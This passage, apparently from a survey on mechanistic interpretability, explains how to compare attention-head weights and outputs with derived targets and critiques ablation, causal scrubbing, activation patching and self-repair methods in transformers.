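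A functional description is less useful for predicting how changing a network will affect its outputs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of their constant-attention network, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong when a and b were certain distances apart. The pizza formula predicts such failures because its scores shrink towards zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Neither the clock formula nor the statement that the network adds modulo 59 predicts them.

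## Does comparing weights settle more than comparing outputs?

Comparing outputs tests a hypothesis only on the sequences the researcher tries. A head's weights determine what it does on every input, so if they equal the weights the hypothesis predicts, the hypothesis also holds on sequences nobody has tested. But many different sets of weights can make a head behave in exactly the same way, and researchers usually measure agreement between weights with cosine similarity too.

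### Different weights, same head

Changes to the output matrix W_O can cancel not only a rescaling of the value matrix W_V but also far more general changes. Take any invertible matrix R, replace W_V with R W_V, and replace W_O with W_O R⁻¹:

(W_O R⁻¹)(R W_V) = W_O W_V

The simplest example is an R that reverses every sign. The new value and output matrices then each have a cosine of −1 with the old ones, but the head writes the same vectors as before. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that any invertible R leaves the head's output unchanged, so that output determines only the product of the two matrices. In a head with 128 dimensions, R contains 16,384 numbers that make no difference to the model.

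The query and key matrices can similarly change without affecting the attention scores, because the scores depend only on their product. Many current models limit which changes are possible by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. In these models, adjusting the key matrix can no longer undo most changes to the query matrix, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by the same number still leaves the scores unchanged.

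*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) therefore describes each head by its query–key product and its value–output product. These products are still not unique within a layer. Heads can swap places, and two heads with the same attention pattern can divide the sum of their value–output products between them in any proportion, because only the sum affects the model. If a layer contains such a pair, a researcher should compare the target with that sum.

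Tests that average two sets of weights can also mislead, because different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a one-dimensional head has a value weight and an output weight of 1, and another has −1 for both. The heads behave identically, but averaging their weights gives 0, so the averaged head outputs nothing. Averaging the products of their weights gives the correct value, 1. Theus and colleagues found straight paths of low loss between independently trained GPT-2 models after correcting for several kinds of weight changes that don't affect a model's output, whereas reordering components alone often left a barrier of higher loss. The failure of the averaged weights in von Oswald and colleagues' five-layer model is therefore only weak evidence that the network ran a different algorithm.

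Yamagiwa and colleagues instead compare the subspaces that heads read from and write to. Inserting R doesn't change these subspaces. But this comparison ignores how a head maps what it reads to what it writes, so two heads could use the same subspaces for different computations.

Comparing products still doesn't show how much a mismatch matters, because some directions rarely occur in the inputs. Suppose a value–output product multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 3, while the target multiplies them by 1 and 0. Their cosine is 0.32, but the outputs are identical if the second coordinate of every input is zero. Conversely, a product that multiplies the coordinates by 10 and 1 has a cosine of 0.98 with a target that multiplies them by 10 and −1, but the two give opposite outputs for any input along the second coordinate.

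### Weights predicted from word statistics

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh et al., 2026) derives the weights a transformer should have early in training on ordinary text. The model has attention layers but no MLPs, and its residual stream has one coordinate for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer has a single attention matrix in place of separate queries and keys, and a single value matrix that writes directly to the residual stream. The model therefore learns the products directly, which avoids the problem of equivalent factors. A final readout matrix turns the residual stream into scores for the next token.

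The predictions combine three statistics of the training text:

- **Bigrams (B).** How often one token directly follows another, minus what we would expect if every token were equally likely to come next. In the children's stories used for the experiment, "red" is linked to "ball" and "truck".
- **Interchangeability (BᵀB).** How similar the tokens that come before two given tokens are. This links "happy" to "sad" and "excited".
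- **Context (Φ).** How often one token appears anywhere earlier in the text than another, again after centring. This links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

The formulas come from the first few gradient steps of a model whose weights all start at zero. The model initially gives every token the same probability, so the first step moves the readout matrix towards B, the difference between the real next-token frequencies and uniform ones. The other matrices stay at zero because their gradients pass through matrices that are still zero. The value matrix starts to change at the second step, when the readout matrix is nonzero, and the attention matrix starts to change at the third, when the value matrix is nonzero too.

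With a learning rate of η, sequences of length T and s steps, the predictions are:

| Matrix | Predicted weights | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | sη · B | 3s²η² |
| Value | ½ s(s − 1)η² · ΦᵀBᵀ | 12s³η³ |
| Attention | s(s − 1)(s − 2)(3s − 1)/24 · η⁴ · Q | 13s⁵η⁵T |

The errors are straight-line distances between matrices, with each matrix treated as one long vector. Q combines all three statistics. It gives a pair of tokens a high score if attending to one helps predict what follows the other. A similar formula covers the model's preference for nearby or distant positions. The predictions are the same for every layer.

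The theorem also allows small random starting weights, but it covers only the very beginning of training. For a model with L layers, it requires

s ≤ (1/η) · min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

With three layers, sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, that is five steps.

The guarantee for the attention matrix is weak even within this range. At step five, the theorem allows an error of up to about 2.5 · 10⁻⁵, while the predicted matrix has a length of at most about 10⁻⁷. The theorem would therefore still hold if the learned attention matrix pointed in a completely different direction, so an experiment is needed to check whether it points in the predicted one.

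### The match in a small model

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using the 3,000 most common words. They compared the learned and predicted matrices at checkpoints over 100 epochs (3,200 steps), where an epoch is one pass through the 65,536 training sequences.

With a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest cosine similarity at any checkpoint was 0.9995 for the attention matrices, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the readout matrix. A version with a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces gave similar results over 10 epochs. So the formulas predict the weights' directions well for much longer than the theorem guarantees. But 100 epochs at this learning rate change the weights about as much as 10 epochs at a rate of 0.05, so the results still cover a fairly early stage of training.

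With a learning rate of 0.05, the theorem doesn't cover even a single step. All the cosines were still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, which is the loss when all 3,000 words get equal probability. A loss of 5.35 is equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 210 words, so the model had learned a good deal but still predicted poorly.

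Each matrix has nine million entries, so two random ones would have a cosine very close to zero. A target built from word frequencies alone would be a stricter baseline. B subtracts a uniform distribution, not each word's overall frequency, so every row still reflects how common words like "the" are. A model that had learned only which words are common would therefore match part of B. The bigram target would have to match the weights more closely than this baseline does to show that the model had learned which words follow which.

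### Right direction, wrong size

The theorem predicts the length of each matrix as well as its direction, but Im and colleagues report only cosines. The length of an attention matrix greatly affects what the head does.

Suppose a token's attention scores for two earlier tokens are 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the attention matrix were ten times larger, the scores would be 10 and 0, and the first token would get 99.995% of the attention. If the matrix were a tenth of its original size, the weights would be 0.52 and 0.48. All three matrices have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other, although the head with the smallest matrix mostly averages its inputs and the head with the largest copies from a single token.

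The matrices' lengths would also provide a distinctive test of the theory. According to the formulas, once the number of steps is large, doubling it should double the length of the readout matrix, multiply the value matrix's length by about four and multiply the attention matrix's length by about sixteen. An easy check would be to divide each learned matrix's length by its predicted length at every checkpoint. The formulas assume that the prediction errors stay about as large as at the start, so the learned matrices probably fall short of the predicted lengths later in training, even while their directions still match.

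Im and colleagues also tested how much the model depends on the predicted components. In the model trained at 0.05, they removed from one matrix at a time the part that points along its prediction and measured the loss again:

| Matrix changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Attention, layers 1 to 3 | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value, layers 1 to 3 | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| Readout | 8.287 |

Without the predicted part of the readout matrix, the model does worse than if it gave every word the same probability. Removing the predicted part of an attention matrix makes almost no difference, even though that part contains about half or more of the matrix's squared length. Im and colleagues expected this order, because the attention matrix has the smallest predicted updates. The attention result means that a cosine above 0.7 can describe weights that the model hardly uses.

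The large effects are harder to interpret. Removing a component that has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the weight matrix also reduces the matrix's norm by nearly 30%. Scaling down the whole matrix by the same amount would show how much of the damage comes from the smaller norm alone.

### Covariance matrices in Pythia-1.4B

Most language models have separate query and key matrices, several heads per layer, MLPs and a residual stream much narrower than the vocabulary, so their weights can't be compared directly with the formulas. Im and colleagues instead compared relationships between tokens in Pythia-1.4B, an open model with published training checkpoints.

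They gave the model one token at a time and recorded its vector after each layer. They then computed a covariance matrix from these vectors, with a row and a column for each token. Each entry measures how similar two tokens' vectors are. They computed the same kind of matrix from the value formula, using 100,000 samples of web text, and took the cosine similarity between the two matrices. Since each token is the only input, it can attend only to itself, so attention patterns don't affect this comparison.

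For attention, they multiplied each head's query and key matrices, averaged the products over heads, and used the token vectors to turn the result into a table of scores between tokens. They then compared covariance matrices as before. Pythia rotates its queries and keys according to position, so the plain product gives the scores only for tokens at zero distance. Averaging can also cancel opposite scores from different heads, but a separate analysis of individual heads avoids this.

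Early in training, the agreement was very strong in every layer for the token vectors and in every layer but the first for attention. It later weakened, starting with the earlier layers. Heads in layer 13 diverged from one another sooner than those in layers 2 and 24. A second collection of web text gave very similar results.

A high cosine between covariance matrices is less impressive than one between vectors, because it can't be negative. Let e_i be the model's vector for token i and f_i the target's. The dot product of the two tables is

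Σ (e_i · e_j)(f_i · f_j), summed over all pairs of tokens i and j

which equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix EᵀF, where E and F have these vectors as their rows. The lowest possible value is therefore zero. Like CKA, this comparison ignores rotations, so it can't test whether a layer writes in the predicted direction.

As with CKA, the chance value is above zero. For independent vectors spread evenly in all directions, it is about d / (d + V + 1), where d is the width and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Pythia-1.4B has a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, which gives 0.04. The target's vectors are wider, with one coordinate per token, and using that width for one of the two sets raises the chance value to about 0.14, which is still low.

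A direction shared by all the vectors in a set can raise the cosine between tables sharply, because it adds the same positive number to each of the table's 2.5 billion entries. If a shared vector supplies only 10% of the squared length in each of two otherwise unrelated sets of width 2,048, the cosine between their tables is about 0.95, even when the two shared vectors are unrelated to each other. For two individual vectors with the *same* shared part, 10% would give a cosine of only 0.1.

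Subtracting the average vector over all tokens removes the problem, and the result is then linear CKA. Im and colleagues write that using covariance controls for shifts in the embedding space, which is true if they centred the vectors this way. But some standard software instead subtracts from each token's vector the average of its own coordinates, which leaves most shared directions in place. The paper doesn't specify the centring, even in the appendices, and it reports no random baseline, so the high cosines are hard to interpret by themselves.

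The changes over time are somewhat better evidence, since a fixed chance level can't explain why agreement falls earlier in some layers than in others. But a shared direction could also grow or shrink during training. Scoring Pythia's untrained checkpoint would help. Shuffling the target's rows among tokens would also help, because it preserves any shared direction but destroys the relationships between particular tokens.

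### Do language models have weights like the constructions?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, used weights to argue against the hypothesis that language models learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

In that construction, the query and key matrices have ones along part of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If the matrices were scaled up to fit the vectors of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, more than 99.99% of the query and key entries would be zero, as would about 75% of the value entries. Shen and colleagues found far fewer zeros in LLaMA's actual matrices, even when they counted every weight below a small threshold as zero.

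This rules out the construction as written, but not an equivalent version. The number of zeros depends on the coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. For example, a matrix that keeps the first of two coordinates and erases the second has three zeros out of four entries. After a 45-degree rotation, every entry is ½ or −½, but the matrix still keeps one direction and erases the other. A fairer test would use singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions and don't change under rotation. In the construction, the singular values of the query–key product are all 1 or 0, up to an overall scale.

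Shen and colleagues also compared checkpoints of another model, GPT-J, between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. Its weights kept changing, while its accuracy with eight examples in the prompt stayed about the same on four datasets. They conclude that in-context learning works with a family of weights, so a proof for one choice of weights is not enough. But some of the changes could have replaced weights with equivalent ones, and some could have affected unrelated abilities. Tracking each head's two weight products would at least exclude the first possibility.

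They also object that the construction contains the factor η/N, so the weights would have to change with the number of examples N. This is a problem for a linear head, but less of one for the softmax heads in language models, because a softmax head that attends equally to N examples already divides by N.

Shen and colleagues' most robust argument doesn't use weights. An ordinary gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. They gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders and found that its predictions varied much more than those of copies finetuned on the examples in different orders. A change of coordinates can't explain this difference. The result rules out exact equivalence with gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but a model could still compute something close to a gradient step that counts some positions more than others.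 Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis they tested, which covers every pretrained transformer and every well-defined task, may be too strong. Their results don't contradict the finding that the small linear heads von Oswald and colleagues trained had rescaled products that looked like the constructed ones.

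## Which interventions show that the model uses the derived computation?

A head's output can closely match a derived target even if the matching part has no effect on the model's predictions. To test this, a researcher can change the head's output while the model runs and see what happens to the predictions.

The target suggests a direct way to do this. Split the head output on each sequence into three parts:

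h = μ + t + e

where μ is the head's average output over a dataset, t is the centred target and e is what the target leaves unexplained. Then run the model on the same sequences with the intact output, with μ + t, with μ alone and with μ + e. Replacing the output with μ alone is called mean ablation. If the target also predicts the constant part, the raw target takes the place of μ + t.

Suppose the loss is 2.00 for the intact model and 2.10 after mean ablation. The other two runs then separate these cases:

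| Loss with μ + t | Loss with μ + e | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.10 | The model uses what the target describes and doesn't need the rest |
| 2.10 | 2.00 | The model uses only what the target misses |
| 2.05 | 2.05 | Both parts contribute |
| 2.00 | 2.00 | Either part is enough |
| 2.10 | 2.10 | The model needs both parts together |

Even when the cosine between a head's output and its target is 0.99, later layers may use only the 2% of the output's squared length that the target misses. If mean ablation leaves the loss unchanged at 2.00, we learn little, because either the head's variation doesn't matter on these sequences or other components compensate when it is removed.

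Inserting the target vector also tests its length, which cosine similarity ignores. If the theory doesn't determine the scale, the researcher should fit it on sequences not used in the test.

In a more demanding version, the researcher inserts the target for a different sequence. In the sequence a b c a d a, an induction head should write d at the end. If the researcher inserts the target for b instead, the model should start to predict b. A specific change like this is better evidence than a rise in the loss.

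### Loss recovered

Researchers often summarise such a test as the loss recovered, the share of the ablation damage that the target repairs:

(L_ablated − L_target) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

If the loss is 2.00 for the intact model, 2.02 with the target inserted and 2.10 after mean ablation, the recovery is 0.08/0.10 = 80%. Zero ablation, which replaces the head's output with the zero vector, might raise the loss to 3.00. The recovery is then 0.98/1.00 = 98%, although inserting the target raises the loss by 0.02 in both cases. It is therefore best to report the losses along with the percentage.

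### When zero and mean ablation disagree

Zero ablation removes the constant part of a head's output along with everything else. Later layers received that constant throughout training, so removing it may disrupt their computation even if it contains no information about the particular sequence.

In a 2026 experiment on the model Gemma-2-2B, the choice of ablation changed which head seemed to matter. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of them active at a time. One feature responded strongly to repeated tokens. The researcher then ablated heads in layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 sequences containing a repeated token and measured the change in that feature's activity:

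| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Head 3 appears to drive the feature under zero ablation, but no head appears to under mean ablation, where head 2 has the largest effect. The two methods agreed on a different feature, where ablating head 6 reduced the feature by about 30% with either method.

The likely explanation is that head 3's constant output supports the feature, while its variation between these sequences does not. But the researcher took the mean over the same sequences, all of which contain a repeated token. If head 3 signals a repetition on all of them, part of that signal remains after mean ablation. Replacing the head's output with its mean over ordinary text would remove more of the signal. The experiment covers only one layer of one model.

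### Resampling and causal scrubbing

The mean may also be a vector that the head never writes. If a head writes (1, 0) on half the sequences and (−1, 0) on the other half, its mean is the zero vector. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) therefore recommends resampling ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on a different sequence, chosen at random. This keeps the usual range of outputs but breaks their connection to the current sequence.

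Resampling increases the loss more than mean ablation does. Suppose a head's output is a single number that equals the right answer, and the loss is the squared error. Mean ablation gives an average loss equal to the output's variance. Resampling gives twice that, because the current output and its replacement both vary. A target whose mean squared error is 20% of the variance would recover 80% of the loss relative to mean ablation and 90% relative to resampling.

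Causal scrubbing extends resampling to a hypothesis about a whole network:

1. State which components matter and which feature of the input each one represents.
2. Replace each important component's activation with its activation on another input that has the same value of that feature.
3. Do the same for the components that feed into it, back to the input.
4. Give everything that the hypothesis treats as unimportant a random input.
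5. Compare the average loss with that of the intact model.

For the one-step gradient head, two sets of examples are equivalent if they have the same Σ y_i x_i. For example, the points (1, 0) with label 2 and (0, 1) with label −1 give (2, −1), and so do the points (2, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label −1. Swapping the head's output between these two prompts changes nothing if the head takes one gradient step, but changes the prediction if it solves the regression exactly, because the hidden vectors are then (2, −1) and (0.5, −1), respectively.

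Such exact matches are rare when the target is continuous, and causal scrubbing does not allow approximate ones. Redwood Research worked around this limit in a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. They hypothesized that one first-layer head computes the share of parentheses from a given position onward that are open. They predicted the head's output from that share and treated the rest of the output as an error term. Swapping the error term between random inputs left the loss recovered at 88%, so the error term contributed little to the model's performance.

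In a control, replacing the head's whole output on these paths with its output on a random input still recovered 84%, which makes the 88% less impressive. Before the researchers specified how later heads get their information, the hypothesis had recovered 93%. The specific claim therefore accounts for about four of the nine percentage points between 84% and 93%.

The full hypothesis about this model recovered 72% of the loss, measured against a loss of 4.30 for shuffled labels. The model altered to test the hypothesis had a loss of 1.22. This is worse than the loss of 0.573 from always giving "balanced" a probability of 26%, its share of the data. With that as the reference, the recovery would be about −113%. The hypothesis still captures something, since the altered model classified 82% of sequences correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. The altered model's loss is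 high partly because it is very confident when it is wrong.

### What causal scrubbing can miss

A wrong feature passes an intervention test if it nearly always agrees with the right one. Redwood Research first assumed that two heads check whether the numbers of open and closed parentheses are equal, which recovered 88%. When Redwood added that the heads also check whether the first parenthesis is open, the figure rose to 93%. The 88% alone did not show that the first hypothesis was incomplete.

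*practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on small hand-built programs whose workings were known. For a program that adds four digits, the score correctly got worse as more of the hypothesized order of addition was wrong. But the method couldn't distinguish a program that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y from the hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y, because the two always agree for positive numbers. A more detailed hypothesis that includes the intermediate steps can expose this difference.

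Errors can also cancel in the average loss. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 1 on half the sequences and 3 on the other half, and the swaps reverse these losses. The average stays at 2 even though every prediction has changed. Comparing predictions sequence by sequence would reveal this, but would also penalise a hypothesis for random variation it isn't meant to explain. Another remedy is to let an opponent choose whichever swaps permitted by the hypothesis raise the loss the most.

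Leaving out a component that works against the proposed mechanism can make the mechanism look more complete than it is. For example, Redwood Research describes heads that suppress a rule of thumb where it would mislead. On data where the rule works, removing those heads lowers the loss, which hides other gaps in the explanation.

### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether heads that pass the usual checks hold a computation that also works in a different prompt. The study covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five families of questions: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It asked four things about a head:

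- Does removing it damage one family of questions more than the others?
- Can a simple classifier read the type of question from its activation?
- After removal, does restoring its original activation repair the damage?
- Does moving its activation from, say, an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt make the model add?

The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family. The representative results include eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three checks, with restoration at the prompt's positions repairing at least 70% of the damage, but none of the eight passed the transfer test.

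The clock-time results in Qwen show why the controls matter. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 for clock times and by at most 0.486 in other families. Restoring the most important head's activation at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage. Moving that activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. The corresponding rise was 1.338 when both prompts asked for the same operation, and the patch also made unrelated answers in the right format more likely. The patch therefore probably moved general information about the prompt, although the 1.209 rise alone would look like a successful transfer.

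In other cases the patch did almost nothing. One Llama head for digit questions had a restoration score of 100% but a transfer effect of only 0.001. Moving five Mistral heads between comparison prompts reduced accuracy from 73% to 64.5%, but a control in which both prompts had the same answer reduced it more, from 72.5% to 60%.

Quirke removed heads by zero ablation, so some of these results may have another explanation. A head might write nearly the same useful constant on every prompt. Removing it would then do damage and restoring it would repair that damage, but moving its activation between prompts would change little. A classifier could still read the question family from small variations around the constant. Classifiers told question families apart at least as well using randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Mean ablation would test this explanation.

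The transfer test can detect a portable state in some settings. In Qwen, a function vector raised success from 26.7% to 80% on prompts that left the task open, but it never overrode an explicit instruction. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the instruction in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. This worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two didn't form a strong, compact state to move. The failures in the large models therefore don't prove that no such state exists.

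A failed transfer doesn't always refute a derived target, because the target's formula determines what should transfer. An induction head's output represents the token to copy, not the operation of copying, so moving it to another prompt should transfer the token. A researcher who expected it to transfer the operation would wrongly reject the hypothesis.

### Patching one direction

A target may describe only one direction in an activation. A researcher can then patch that direction alone, replacing the activation a with

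a + (v · (a′ − a)) v

where a′ is the activation on another prompt and v is a vector of length 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so x normally affects the output only through the third. When x = 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1). Patching in the activation for x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes it to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, although the third number is still 1. The patch produces this match by using variation in the first number to make the second nonzero.

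Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2's choice between two names. They trained one direction in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream, to transfer information about the order of the names. The table shows how much each reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the preference reversed on average. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the next matrix erases.

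| Patch | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching one direction has a far larger effect than patching the whole activation, and most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, all three patches work. In an earlier experiment, the researchers found an effective direction even in an MLP with random weights.

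In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and conclude that the search had found no relevant structure in the MLP. A large percentage change in preference can also mean little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, so one that shifts the preference by half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer.

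Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for disconnected parts would reject the third number in the small network, even though it is the right place to patch. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that the patch then moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But this vector has a length of 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. Once the vector is rescaled, the patch moves the output to 5. The rescaled test would also pass the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because a network with a single output, unlike GPT-2's MLP with its 768 outputs, has only one connected direction. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works.

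They argue more broadly that activations naturally vary in directions that later computation ignores, so a direction isn't necessarily wrong because part of it is disconnected. It is safer to compare the patch with a patch of the whole component and to check that the direction's connected part varies on ordinary inputs. Replacing a head's whole output avoids having to choose a direction, but the vector μ + e may still be unlike anything the head normally writes and may activate a dormant pathway.

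### Backup heads

Removing a head can also understate its importance, because other components compensate for the loss. Researchers first saw this when GPT-2 had to choose between names. When they removed the main heads, backup heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same for whole attention layers in factual recall.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token, excluding its influence on later layers. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and replacing its output with a random sample lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many later heads showed some repair when replaced, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the score rose.

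Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from a backup component. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation divides by less and scales up all the remaining scores. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the smaller divisor scales up the remaining scores by 2%. The new score is 1.02 · 9.5 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the repair.

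*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent backups were active all along. In the name task, several heads already oppose the main heads in the intact model. Removing the main heads also removes this opposition, so the model appears to have repaired itself.

Removing one head at a time is a poor way to find backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking GPT-2's heads by the damage from removing each one placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. An updated ranking, made after the three main heads were removed, did so 94% of the time.

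Backups also distort the loss recovered. Suppose mean ablation raises the loss by 0.10 without backups but by only 0.03 with them, while substituting the target still raises it by 0.02. The recovery falls from 80% to 33%, although the target is no worse. Ablating the backups in every run, including the intact reference run, gives a fairer comparison. The researcher can also hold later components at their original values to isolate the head's direct effect.

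### When the head's output is the prediction

In the one-head regression model, only a fixed readout follows the head. Inserting the target therefore makes it the prediction, and the researcher can calculate its loss from numbers they already have. Because there are no later layers, the intervention can't show whether they use the head's output. Tests outside the training range are more useful here.

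The loss recovered can be higher for the wrong hypothesis. The trained head and one gradient step both leave about half of the labels' variance unexplained, so the gradient step recovers 100% relative to mean ablation. An exact solver would have no error and recover 200%, although it describes the head badly.

Intervention would add more in the Mess3 model, where an MLP follows the head. At x = 0.15, the plane that should contain the constrained beliefs holds 89% of the variance after attention. Replacing the part of the activations outside that plane with its average would show whether the MLP's predictions depend on the other 11%.
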